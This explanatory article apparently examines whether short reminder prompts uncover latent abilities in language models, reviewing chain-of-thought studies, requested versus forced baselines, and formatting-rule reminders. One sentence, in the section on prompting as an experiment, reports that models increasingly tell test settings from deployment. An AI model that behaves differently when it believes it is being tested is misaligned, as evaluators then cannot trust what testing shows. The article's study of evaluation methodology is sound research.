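# Whether reminder prompts bring out latent capabilities in language models

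## What is a reminder prompt, and what is a latent capability?

A reminder prompt is a short addition to a language model's input that points to some feature of the task without giving a procedure, worked example or answer. An example is "Note that the lengths are in different units." People add reminders because a model that fails at a task sometimes succeeds when someone rewords the request slightly. Such cases motivate the idea of a latent capability, which is something a model can do with its present weights (the numbers it learned in training) but does not do under the prompt in use. A reminder that raises a score may have uncovered a latent capability or had some other effect, and experiments are needed to tell which.

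### Some basic terms

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A prompt is the input that a user or another program gives the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, for instance a thousand arithmetic problems with known answers. A reasoning model is one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a task, and it changes the model's weights, whereas prompting does not. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts; van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this a harness.

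### From repetition to worked examples

In an invented problem, a carpenter saws 45 cm and then 300 mm off a 2 m plank. How many centimetres are left? The answer is 200 − 45 − 30 = 125. An evaluator who wants to help a model solve the problem can add a little or a lot to the question.

| Addition | Wording | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The whole question, printed twice | Nothing new |
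| Reminder prompt | "Note that the lengths are in different units." | A pointer to something already visible in the question |
| General instruction | "Work carefully and check your result." | A way of working that suits any task |
| Informative hint | "1 m is 100 cm, and 10 mm is 1 cm." | Facts that the question leaves out |
| Worked example | "A pipe is 3 m long. Cutting off 50 cm and 200 mm leaves 300 − 50 − 20 = 230 cm." | The procedure itself, ready to copy |

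The rows are ordered roughly by how much the prompt gives the model, from nothing to the full method. The order is only rough because a general instruction such as "Let's think step by step" contains less about the plank than the reminder does, but does suggest how to proceed.

Reminders are also hard to separate from other kinds of help. Almost any current model has seen the conversion between millimetres and centimetres many times in training, so the line "10 mm is 1 cm" probably works as a reminder. If the question used an obscure historical measure instead, a sentence of the same form would give the model new information. Whether a sentence reminds or informs depends on what the weights already hold, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. Even a pure reminder reveals which feature of the problem matters, because its writer has already picked that feature out.

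Reminders in experiments tend to combine several rows of the table. *Did You Forget What I Asked? (2026)*, a study of formatting rules that models drop when they have other work to do, used a template that opens with the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION:", restates the rule, sets the task, and closes with "Remember to follow ALL of my formatting instructions above." The study counts two changes, the heading and the closing sentence. If the template helps, an evaluator cannot tell from the result alone which change helped.

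### What it takes to call a capability latent

Researchers use the word "capability" loosely, as *Beyond Leaderboards (2026)* points out. The paper proposes using the word only for a named behaviour that someone can observe in an application, measure, and find to differ between models. This definition is a convenient convention, and the paper presents it as nothing more, but it excludes any ability that a model has not yet shown.

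*The Master Key Hypothesis (2026)* does leave room. It takes a set of questions Q and a set of prompts P, scores the model on every combination, and calls the capability present if the average score stays well above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording:

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ, with q drawn from Q and p from P.

Here M is the model and m is the score it gets on question q under prompt p. The same paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering a model's internal signals while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. Although the formula is exact, its result depends on P, and someone has to decide which prompts are fair to include. Suppose a model solves 40% of plank problems as they stand and 90% with the reminder, and suppose τ is 60%. By the formula, the model lacks the capability if P contains only plain prompts and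 has it if P contains only prompts with the reminder. If P is half of each, the average is 65% and the model narrowly passes.

A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement (2026)*, a model may miss an item because its output was unstable, the wording was ambiguous, or the grading program misread the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion under particular constraints. A child can fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the question. Similarly, a model can fail such a test because it cannot produce the required format, even when it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

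A single success is weak evidence of a capability. A model that solves some problem on 5% of its attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in twenty tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives? (2026)* therefore requires a minimum probability of success before calling a capability stable, and treats anything rarer as a possible lucky guess. The model may also be reciting the answer, if the question and its answer were in the training data. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how people err in both directions, by too readily reading human-like abilities into an output and by dismissing an ability because the model does not reach it in a recognisably human way.

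*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) gives a small example of an unexpressed ability. Shigemura gave three models ten scenarios, each once as a request for a story and once as a request for advice, and repeated the whole set five times. In none of the 300 outputs did a miracle or an unexplained coincidence solve the problem. When he asked the same models directly for examples of such solutions, they supplied them in 80 to 87% of 90 trials. The models could therefore readily produce material that was absent from all 300 outputs. However, the study supports a weaker claim than its title, because one person did all the classifying and listing examples of divine intervention is a different task from building a plot on it.

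Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do. In a search for latent capabilities, the aim is to bring out the best performance the model is capable of. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that different prompting, steering and fine-tuning procedures expose different fractions of a model's latent behaviour. A low score under one procedure therefore doesn't rule out a higher score under another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a trained model's abilities to the level the test's purpose requires, which need not be the model's upper limit. The difference between unlocking and enhancing doesn't matter when measuring a product, but it is central to the question of latent capability, because only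 unlocking implies that the ability was already there.

Evaluators care about latent capabilities because a capability they miss in testing may appear once the model is in use and many people try many different wordings. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

### Prompting as an experiment

A single answer proves little, so the evidence has to come from trials that deliberately vary the prompt. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that such trials are behavioural science and deserve to be treated as science. They distinguish this prompt science from prompt engineering, which is the search for the wording that scores best on a given model and task. In prompt science, researchers use a model's inputs to find and confirm regularities in its outputs, and their claims must be falsifiable.

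Their account of shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, shows the method at its best. An early exploratory study of the model GPT-4 had suggested several new abilities. McCoy and colleagues then varied the prompts systematically and found that a model could decode text in such a cipher but had trouble encoding it. It also handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did drastically worse on others. These tests showed, without any examination of the model's internals, that "can use shift ciphers" was too generous a description.

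Critics object that prompts are brittle because a trivial change of wording can change a score substantially. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity makes prompt engineering harder but the science more powerful, since it exposes the cues a model uses to fill in missing context. That seems right for a researcher who wants to map those cues, but it is less reassuring for one who wants to attribute a particular gain to a particular reminder.

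Another objection is that anyone who tries enough prompts will find one that makes the model look good. They reply that a model can be evaluated only as part of a system that includes a prompt and a method for choosing its output, so a better result under a better prompt is a capability of that system. This is good enough for someone choosing a product, but it doesn't establish that the capability was latent in the model. A worked example is part of the system too, so this view can't distinguish an ability the prompt uncovered from one it supplied. The reply also doesn't help when someone chooses the wording using the same questions that supply the final score, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

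Their claim that language models have an advantage over human subjects because the models "do not suffer from observer effects" no longer holds up well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so an experimenter cannot simply assume that behaviour under test carries over to deployment.

### Why a score rises

Suppose an evaluator adds the note about units and the model solves more plank problems than before. There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

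- The model used an ability it had. Its weights already supported the conversion, and the plain question did not trigger it. This is the only one of the five that by itself justifies talk of a latent capability.
- The prompt supplied missing information. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why (2026)*, which deals with models that handle images as well as text, compares a model's unaided score on a task with its score once the evaluator has filled in the correct results of the steps that come before. Hand a model the figures 200, 45 and 30 and it only has to subtract. Success then locates the earlier failure in the conversion, and it is no evidence that the model can convert.
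- The prompt bought more written computation. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token of output, and it can read back what it has written, so three lines of working give it more to go on than a bare "125". If that is all the reminder achieved, any other addition that produces working of the same kind and length should help as much, whether or not it mentions units.
- The prompt caused a default shift, a change in which answer the model favours across the board. Say the evaluator asks of each problem whether it mixes units, and 80 problems in 100 do. A reminder that pushes the model to answer "yes" every time earns a score of 80 without any attention to the units. Paired scoring catches this: the evaluator tests each problem in a mixed-unit and a single-unit version and gives credit only if the answer changes accordingly.
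- The gain is noise. The same prompt can score differently on two runs, and outputs vary somewhat even at the setting that should remove random choice, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out. A few extra correct answers on a short test may mean nothing.

### Why a score stays put

When a reminder doesn't improve the score, the result is just as easy to misread. The model may already be near the maximum. A current model would very likely solve the plank problem unaided, and if it solves 98 out of 100 such problems, a reminder can add at most two correct answers. Or the model may lack the ability, in which case reminding it about the units won't help and only training will.

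A reminder may also fail because it addresses the wrong obstacle. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models (2026)* tried to make models forget as people do, so that they could stand in for human subjects in ten memory tasks. Without instructions to forget, the models recalled strings of twenty digits perfectly, where people average 6.88. Reminding them of the limits of human memory barely changed their behaviour on most tasks and sometimes made it less human. Adding a memory module made their behaviour on the digit task much more human. The reminder probably failed because the models could still read the digits in the prompt, but the models may also have lacked the ability to imitate forgetting. The failed reminder is consistent with both explanations, and it took the memory module to show that the larger system could produce the behaviour.

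Finally, a reminder can help with one goal and hurt another. A model that responds to the note about units may write out every conversion when the user wanted only a number. A grading program that accepts only "125" will then mark the answer wrong, even though the arithmetic has improved. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore (2025)* describes a related harm, in which more detailed and structured prompts stopped helping beyond a certain level of capability and could interfere with reasoning that the model already did well. The paper compares this to experts who stumble when they have to follow explicit rules. The comparison is suggestive but does not establish a mechanism, and a one-line reminder imposes far less structure than the prompts the paper describes.

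## Does asking a model to think step by step still help?

"Let's think step by step" is probably the best-known short addition to a prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues found that adding it to reasoning problems raised accuracy on one set of arithmetic questions from 17.7% to 78.7%. They took such gains as a hint of "untapped" ability. The phrase is an instruction, but it doesn't name a method for the task, such as converting millimetres or subtracting one length from another, so any method in the reply has to come from the model's own weights. This makes the phrase very similar to a reminder prompt for the purpose of studying latent capability.

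### The original experiment

Other researchers had already shown that models do better at arithmetic when the prompt contains worked examples with every step written out, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples. They began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. They then gave the model the question and its reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number it produced. For comparison, they skipped the reasoning and began the reply with "The answer (arabic numerals) is".

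In one example, a juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. When GPT-3 had to say at once how many blue golf balls there were, it answered 8. When it was asked to think step by step, it first worked out that there were 8 golf balls, then halved that and answered 4.

Most of the paper's results come from text-davinci-002, a later model in the GPT-3 line. The phrase raised its accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems also used in most later studies. Google's much larger PaLM model improved by similar amounts. The phrase did little for small models or for problems that need only one step. On a commonsense benchmark, it lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

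Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other openings on the first set of arithmetic questions. The model scored 77.3% with "First," and 57.5% with "Let's think". With "Abrakadabra!" it scored only 15.5% and with "It's a beautiful day." only 13.1%, both slightly below its score when answering immediately. The model could still write out its working after an irrelevant opening, but apparently it either didn't or did so badly. It therefore needed words that led it to reason, as well as room to write.

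Some of the reported gains from the step-by-step phrase depended heavily on how the prompt asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one wording. With the plainer wording "The answer is", the phrase lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 52.3%. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects answers in an unusable format. The large gains on arithmetic remained with the plainer wording.

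In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied where chain-of-thought prompting helps. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets. In the published comparisons, chain-of-thought prompting added an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

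They also separated planning a solution, such as turning a story into equations, from carrying it out. Written steps helped mainly with carrying it out, and models did better still when they wrote the plan and a conventional solver program did the calculation. This suggests that the phrase works largely by getting models to calculate in writing. Kojima and colleagues may still be right about untapped ability, because the phrase gave the models room to calculate but didn't tell them what to write. Their results show that the models could solve the problems with their existing weights when they wrote out the steps, but not that they could have done so without writing.

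### Smaller gains on newer models

By 2025, the effect looked much weaker. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, found that asking non-reasoning models to reason step by step generally improved their average performance by a small amount. With the same request, reasoning models improved marginally if at all and took much longer to answer.

The request also made answers more variable. Suppose a model solves one question ten times out of ten and another twice out of ten, for an average of 60%. If the request changes those counts to nine and six, the average rises to 75%, but the model now sometimes fails the first question, which is worse for someone who needs a dependable answer to it.

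Meincke and colleagues noticed that many recent models write out some reasoning even when nobody asks for it, and that adding "think step by step" had little effect on those models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to the company's older o-series reasoning models, advises leaving the phrase out because these models already reason internally and it can sometimes hinder them. The guide gives no measurements to support this.

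A comparison of three mid-sized models supports the explanation. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave each model GSM8K problems, first with no instruction and then with the phrase. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 81.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, but only from 83.8% to 86.1% for Mathstral, which its developer tuned for mathematics, and from 88.6% to 90.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

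In one problem about mixing two fruit drinks, Mathstral worked through numbered steps and reached the correct answer, 15 litres of water. Llama began with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through its explanation, and then returned to 16. Asking a model that answers first to "think step by step" can help because it moves the working ahead of the answer, where Mathstral already put it.

Worked examples, which give a model far more information than the phrase does, had become harmful for the specialised model. With examples from the benchmark's own training set, Mathstral never scored above 74.2%, almost ten points below its unaided score. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that these human-written examples distracted the model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style. This seems plausible, because Mathstral's score stayed close to the unaided one when the examples were solutions it had written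 itself.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning models in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested seven small models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on six maths benchmarks. The phrase alone raised accuracy in 28 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 42.3% to 75.6% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

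However, the models behaved oddly when the prompt contained only the problem. Many replies had fewer than 30 tokens of thinking, which is very little for a reasoning model, yet on the hardest benchmark the same 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 interjections such as "Wait" per problem. The phrase probably helped by bringing the models closer to normal behaviour. That is useful to anyone who runs them this way, but it is little evidence about whether the phrase helps a reasoning model that already reasons properly.

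### Requested and forced answers

The gain from adding "think step by step" can shrink because models now score higher without the phrase. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had happened in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They first examined how 20 published comparisons had obtained answers without a chain of thought. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. By their account, Meincke and colleagues ran 25 trials per question and used two conditions for comparison, a request for the answer alone and the question with no added instruction.

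Ariel and colleagues then put every question to each model in three ways.

- For the chain of thought, they used "Let's think step by step."
- For the requested baseline, they asked for the final answer alone, without working, and left the model free to write more.
- For the forced baseline, they made the same request, but they also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 tokens.

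For example, the correct answer to one question about dividing 10 by 2/3 is 3/2. When asked for only the final answer, the model still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and it answered correctly in 84 tokens. In the forced baseline, it wrote "10 × 3/2" in the answer box, which was wrong.

The main panel had 29 open-weight models from five families, with up to 35 billion parameters. Ariel and colleagues later added six larger models and Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode switched off. The benchmarks were GSM8K, 398 competition problems from MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. They averaged every condition over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates to even out the effects of wording and layout.

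An answer counted as long if it ran past 16 tokens. On average, 43% of a model's answers were long on each of the two maths benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. The share also depended on the wording of the request. With no instruction about working, practically every GSM8K answer was long. When the request forbade working "under any circumstances", about one answer in three was still long.

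A long answer doesn't prove that a model reasoned, so Ariel and colleagues had another language model read 2,525 of the answers and checked a sample of its labels against those of two human raters. At most 1% of the short answers contained a reasoning step that wasn't already in the question. The share among long answers was 63% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Many of the other long answers only restated the question or added a preamble.

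Independent work by Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, is evidence that this is not peculiar to one set of prompts. They tested six models, including commercial ones, with the thinking mode switched off or at its lowest setting. On maths problems with open-ended answers, 99.7% of replies still contained explicit reasoning. A strict request to answer without any reasoning reduced this to 62%. It also lowered accuracy by about 15 points among the five models whose thinking mode switches off fully.

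Researchers also found that the form of the question matters. They gave one model, Qwen3-32B, maths questions with numerical answers in three formats. The model gave a bare answer 62.5% of the time when it only had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, 10.5% of the time when it had to choose from several options, and never when it had to produce the number itself. An evaluator who asks for a direct answer is therefore more likely to get one with an easy format than on the open problems where reasoning makes the most difference.

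### What the flagship model gained

Qwen4-Max's results show that the choice of baseline can hide much of the phrase's effect. On the 398 MATH-500 problems, the phrase raised the model's score by 2.7 points over its requested baseline and by 16.0 points over its forced one. When asked for only an answer, as in the requested baseline, the model gave long answers 79% of the time, and all 80 long maths answers in the sample the judge read contained a reasoning step.

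A short calculation connects the two gains. Let C be a model's accuracy with the chain of thought, F its accuracy in the forced baseline and R its accuracy in the requested baseline. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

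The gain against the requested baseline is the gain against the forced baseline multiplied by the share of answers that were short. Ariel and colleagues call this product the corrected gain. For Qwen4-Max it is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, and its 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9 includes 3.4, so the long answers account for most of the difference between the gains against the two baselines.

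The calculation also assumes that the phrase helps equally on the questions a model answers briefly and on those it answers at length. That can't be exactly right, because models wrote long answers more often on harder questions. Still, the formula worked well for Qwen4-Max on a smaller set of 100 questions per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Long requested answers | Gain over requested baseline | Gain over forced baseline | Corrected gain |
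|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 points | 6.1 points | 1.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 3.3 points | 15.0 points | 3.6 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 points | 16.2 points | 9.9 points |

Qwen4-Max still scores 16.0 points higher when it writes out its working, but it now does so without the phrase, which adds only 2.7 points. When the gain from a phrase disappears, the model may already be doing unprompted what the phrase once elicited. In that case the ability is no longer latent, because the model shows it under an ordinary prompt.

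Training can also raise a model's accuracy more than the phrase does. Ariel and colleagues tested eight models with a built-in reasoning mode. One of them, Qwen3-14B, scored 34.5% on MATH-500 in the forced baseline, 87.8% with the phrase and the mode off, and 97.5% with the mode on. On the easier GSM8K problems the gap was small, with 94.8% for the phrase and 96.3% for the mode. Some of the other models did worse with the mode on, largely because they reached the output length limit before finishing.

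### Which models gain more?

The choice of baseline can also change which model appears to gain more from the phrase. Suppose two models both score 60% with the phrase. When forced to answer at once, model A scores 20% and model B scores 30%, so A gains 40 points and B gains 30. Now suppose that, when merely asked for the answer, A reasons in writing three times out of four and B never does. By the formula, A's requested score is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50%, so its gain falls to 10 points while B's stays at 30.

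About one pair of real models in five changed order between the two measures, with little difference between the three benchmarks. Near-ties don't explain this, since 50 of the 314 MATH-500 pairs that stood more than 5 points apart on both measures still changed order. Switching templates under the same baseline reversed only 4 to 8% of pairs. Using the corrected gain cut the number of misordered pairs from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

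Kojima and colleagues reported that larger models gain more from the phrase. Ariel and colleagues retested this on eight series of models, each released in several sizes by a single developer. The table shows the number of series in which the gain rose with model size.

| Benchmark | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

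The claim mostly holds on BIG-Bench Hard and has little support on GSM8K. On MATH-500, whether it holds depends on the baseline. The older claim that chain of thought harms the smallest models rarely held under either baseline.

The pattern is somewhat clearer for capability than for size. Ariel and colleagues measured how much the gain rises for each extra point of a model's baseline accuracy. On MATH-500, it rose by 1.07 points under the forced baseline but only 0.03 under the requested one. On GSM8K, the gain appeared to rise with capability under the forced baseline and fall under the requested one, although neither slope was clearly different from zero. The requested baseline understated how much stronger models benefited from written reasoning. Meincke and colleagues also left models free to reason in their comparisons, which may help explain why they reported that the phrase is most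 useful for older or smaller models.

The six larger models, which ranged from 8.9 to 675 billion parameters, showed no simple relation between size and spontaneous reasoning. When asked for an answer on GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave a long one 41% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model 27%, while the largest Mistral model almost never did. There was only one model of each size, so these results can't establish a trend.

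The same problem can make a helpful prompt look harmful. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved questions, with answers but no working, before each GSM8K problem, accuracy fell by 5.7 points under the requested baseline and rose by 2.9 under the forced one. The examples had taught the models to answer briefly, and the share of long answers dropped from 43.7% to 4.0%. This removed reasoning that the models would otherwise have written under the requested baseline, whereas under the forced baseline they were already writing none. An evaluator who sees a short addition to a prompt lower a score should check whether it also shortened the replies.

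The right baseline depends on the purpose. If a team will just ask its model for an answer, the gain over the requested baseline is the one it will see. Ariel and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical team that could use chain of thought for only a third of its models. When the team planned to use ordinary requests but chose the models by their forced-baseline gains, it gave up about 13 extra points per chosen model on MATH-500. The forced baseline is more informative about whether a model relies on written reasoning, and its results barely changed when the request was worded differently.

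### Limits of the two baselines

The forced baseline can change more than the amount of reasoning. When asked for an answer, one panel model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote a long reply to only 4% of MATH-500 problems, so the two baselines should have given it similar scores. But it scored 36.2% when asked and 50.7% when the evaluators began the reply for it. Ariel and colleagues don't explain why. Without this model, the choice of baseline still reversed 69 of the remaining 378 model pairs on MATH-500, so this model isn't responsible for the main result.

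Lei and colleagues saw other side effects when they wrote the start of the model's reply without imposing such a short limit. Some models gave an answer, then worked through the problem and gave a second answer. Others reasoned inside the answer box. When only the first answer counted, the four models' score on open-ended problems fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Part of that drop surely comes from the missing reasoning, but some may come from the unnatural form of the reply.

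The correction failed on HotpotQA, a benchmark that Ariel and colleagues had held back until their other analyses were complete. The corrected gain misordered 88 of 406 pairs of models, compared with 84 for the uncorrected forced-baseline gain. HotpotQA questions require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the answers are often long names. Chain of thought produced a median gain of only 0.7 points, so small differences were enough to reorder the models. Length was also a poor sign of reasoning. Only 20% of the answers longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, and a cutoff of 64 tokens missed most of the answers that did. Even on the maths benchmarks, about a third of the long answers contained no reasoning step, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

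All four benchmarks are in English, and Qwen4-Max is a single commercial model whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The experiment also won't be easy to repeat on Qwen4-Max's closest competitors because, according to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Unless evaluators can write the start of the reply themselves, they can't get a direct answer from those models without giving them the chance to reason first.

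## Can a reminder restore a rule or deadline the model was already told?

A reminder can change how a model goes about a task, as "Let's think step by step" does, or only repeat a rule or time limit already in the prompt. If a model ignores an instruction that appears once but obeys it when it appears twice, it already had the ability to obey. Two studies, one of formatting rules and one of negotiation deadlines, report large gains from roughly this kind of prompt, but in both, the largest gains came from prompts that did more than repeat the instruction. Repetition alone achieved much less.

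### Formatting rules alongside other work

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Avni Mittal borrows the idea of prospective memory from psychology, which means remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. An instruction stays in a language model's input throughout, so "forgetting" here means that the model complies less often when it has other work to do, rather than that it loses the instruction as a person might.

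Mittal took 90 prompts covering 15 kinds of rule from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a simple program can check, such as using no commas or writing only in capital letters. Each prompt asked for a piece of writing and gave a rule for it. Mittal then added a second task, which was a trivia question, an exam question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five GSM8K maths problems. The models were o4-mini (a reasoning model from OpenAI), DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The whole study covers more than 8,000 prompts.

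Without a second task, the models followed the rule 86 to 89% of the time. Compliance fell in all 18 combinations of model and added task, by 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points in the paper's detailed results and 2 to 21% in its summary. With the reminder format, which highlights the rule at the top and repeats the demand at the end, compliance was 90 to 100%. In each table cell, the first figure is compliance with the plain prompt and the second is with the reminder format.

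| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt only) | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2%, 93.3% | 83.0%, 92.2% | 87.8%, 92.2% |
| One maths problem | 83.6%, 94.8% | 78.5%, 91.5% | 81.9%, 90.0% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7%, 92.6% | 72.2%, 100% | 70.4%, 98.1% |
| News summary | 77.5%, 98.4% | 78.9%, 100% | 86.8%, 100% |

The average gain was 17.7 points for o4-mini, 16.9 for DeepSeek and 12.7 for Llama. These gains are large for so little text, but they are suspicious because the reminder format also beat the plain prompt with no added task. If the reminder only undid the effect of the extra work, it should at most have restored the plain-prompt score. Mittal infers that models can do more than ordinary prompts show, but the prompts used suggest a simpler explanation.

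### What else the reminder format changed

One of the plain prompts asks for an article about conflict in sports teams, written in all capital letters in the style of a screaming coach. It then asks which instrument Jelly Roll Morton played. The matching reminder prompt states the capital-letters rule under a heading, asks a trivia question, and ends with the reminder, but it doesn't ask for the article.

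The model therefore had one thing to write instead of two, and its replies were about half as long. They averaged 248 tokens in the reminder format and 558 in the plain one with a trivia question, and 317 and 624 with one maths problem. The missing article seems at least as important as the heading and the closing sentence, since the experiment was about the effect of having several tasks.

Removing the article also removed an ambiguity about whether a rule covered only the first task or the whole response. One plain prompt asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no further words, and then for a summary of a news story. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath, which counted as a failure. Another prompt asked for exactly three dog names as bullet points, followed by a maths problem about balloons. The same model listed three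 names and then set out its arithmetic as four more list items, so the checking program counted seven. A person might well have applied these rules only to the first task too.

Other failures clearly broke the rule. When a prompt said to use no commas in the response, DeepSeek avoided them in the sentence it had to rewrite but then used two in its arithmetic. Mittal hand-sorted 187 failures in which the model had done the added task correctly into five categories. Four of these categories, covering 169 of the failures, describe replies that followed the rule in one part and broke it in another. In those cases, the models had evidently processed the rule but didn't apply it to the whole reply. A prompt with only one task leaves much less room for that mistake.

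### The closing sentence on its own

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing a reminder by itself. Mittal asked for a short paragraph on a neutral topic, attached one, two, three or five rules, and added zero, one or three maths problems. Half of the prompts ended with a sentence telling the model to remember all the formatting instructions. A reply passed only if it obeyed every rule.

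Average compliance rose from 77.0% to 82.8% for o4-mini, from 77.5% to 79.2% for DeepSeek and from 91.7% to 94.2% for Llama. These gains of 5.8, 1.7 and 2.5 points are much smaller than those in the main experiment. With about 120 prompts on each side, they amount to roughly seven, two and three extra passes.

The reminder's effect varied widely across combinations of rules and maths problems. It raised o4-mini's compliance by 25 points with three rules and one problem, and lowered it by 20 points with two rules and three problems. The text gives these as the extremes, although a caption reports a larger fall for DeepSeek, from 70% to 40%. Mittal concludes that a single general reminder becomes unreliable as the number of rules grows. That may be right, but each combination had only ten prompts and one run, so one reply could move a score by ten points, and a small, steady benefit would produce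 much the same results.

The cases with one rule most resemble the main experiment. With three maths problems added, the closing sentence raised compliance from 94% to 100% for o4-mini and from 80% to 90% for DeepSeek, while Llama scored 100% either way. But this experiment left out four kinds of rule that were awkward to combine with others. Two of them, ending with an exact phrase and writing the whole reply as JSON (a format for structured data), were among those that models broke most often in the main experiment. The closing sentence therefore had less lost compliance to restore, so 1.7 to 5.8 points may understate its contribution in the main experiment. A better test would add only the closing sentence and leave the original writing task, the rule and the added task unchanged.

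### Why rules about the ending fail most

When Mittal added one maths problem to the plain prompts, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other two models. Llama's compliance with the JSON rule fell by 50 points, and DeepSeek's compliance with a set number of bullet points fell by 44. Compliance fell much less for rules about what to avoid. For the ban on commas, it fell by 11 points for DeepSeek and did not fall for the other two models, and no model got worse at avoiding forbidden words. There were only six prompts for each kind of rule, so the pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

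Mittal attributes the pattern to when each rule applies. A ban on commas applies to every token the model writes, while a closing phrase matters only once, after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else. On this account, a reminder at the end of the prompt helps because the model attends more to recent text, but the study didn't examine the models' internals to check this.

The design of the prompts may also explain the result, since compliance fell most for the rules that are hardest to apply to two tasks at once. Adding a second task moves the end of the reply, so to end on "Peace!" a model must either write the summary before the song or save the word until the summary is finished. A JSON reply has to enclose both answers, and a limit on bullet points has to cover both. Avoiding commas takes no such planning.

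Ambiguity can't fully explain the result, though. If the models had generally taken each rule to cover only the first task, they would have used commas freely in their maths answers, and they rarely did. Distance and difficulty of planning probably both contribute, but this experiment varies them together.

### The cost to the added task

Obeying a rule also seemed to make the models worse at their other tasks. With a rule in the reminder format, accuracy on a single maths problem fell from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. Accuracy fell by about 6 to 10 points on exam questions but barely changed on trivia.

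The paper's most striking result is that o4-mini's maths accuracy fell from 93% on one problem without a rule to 27% on three problems with a rule. This drop combines the effect of the rule with the effect of two extra problems. Oddly, accuracy was higher with five problems (53.7%) than with three. Mittal suggests that o4-mini focused its reasoning on the format and neglected the maths. Scoring may also have contributed, because the program takes the last number in a reply as the answer and can mark correct work wrong if the format puts another number there.

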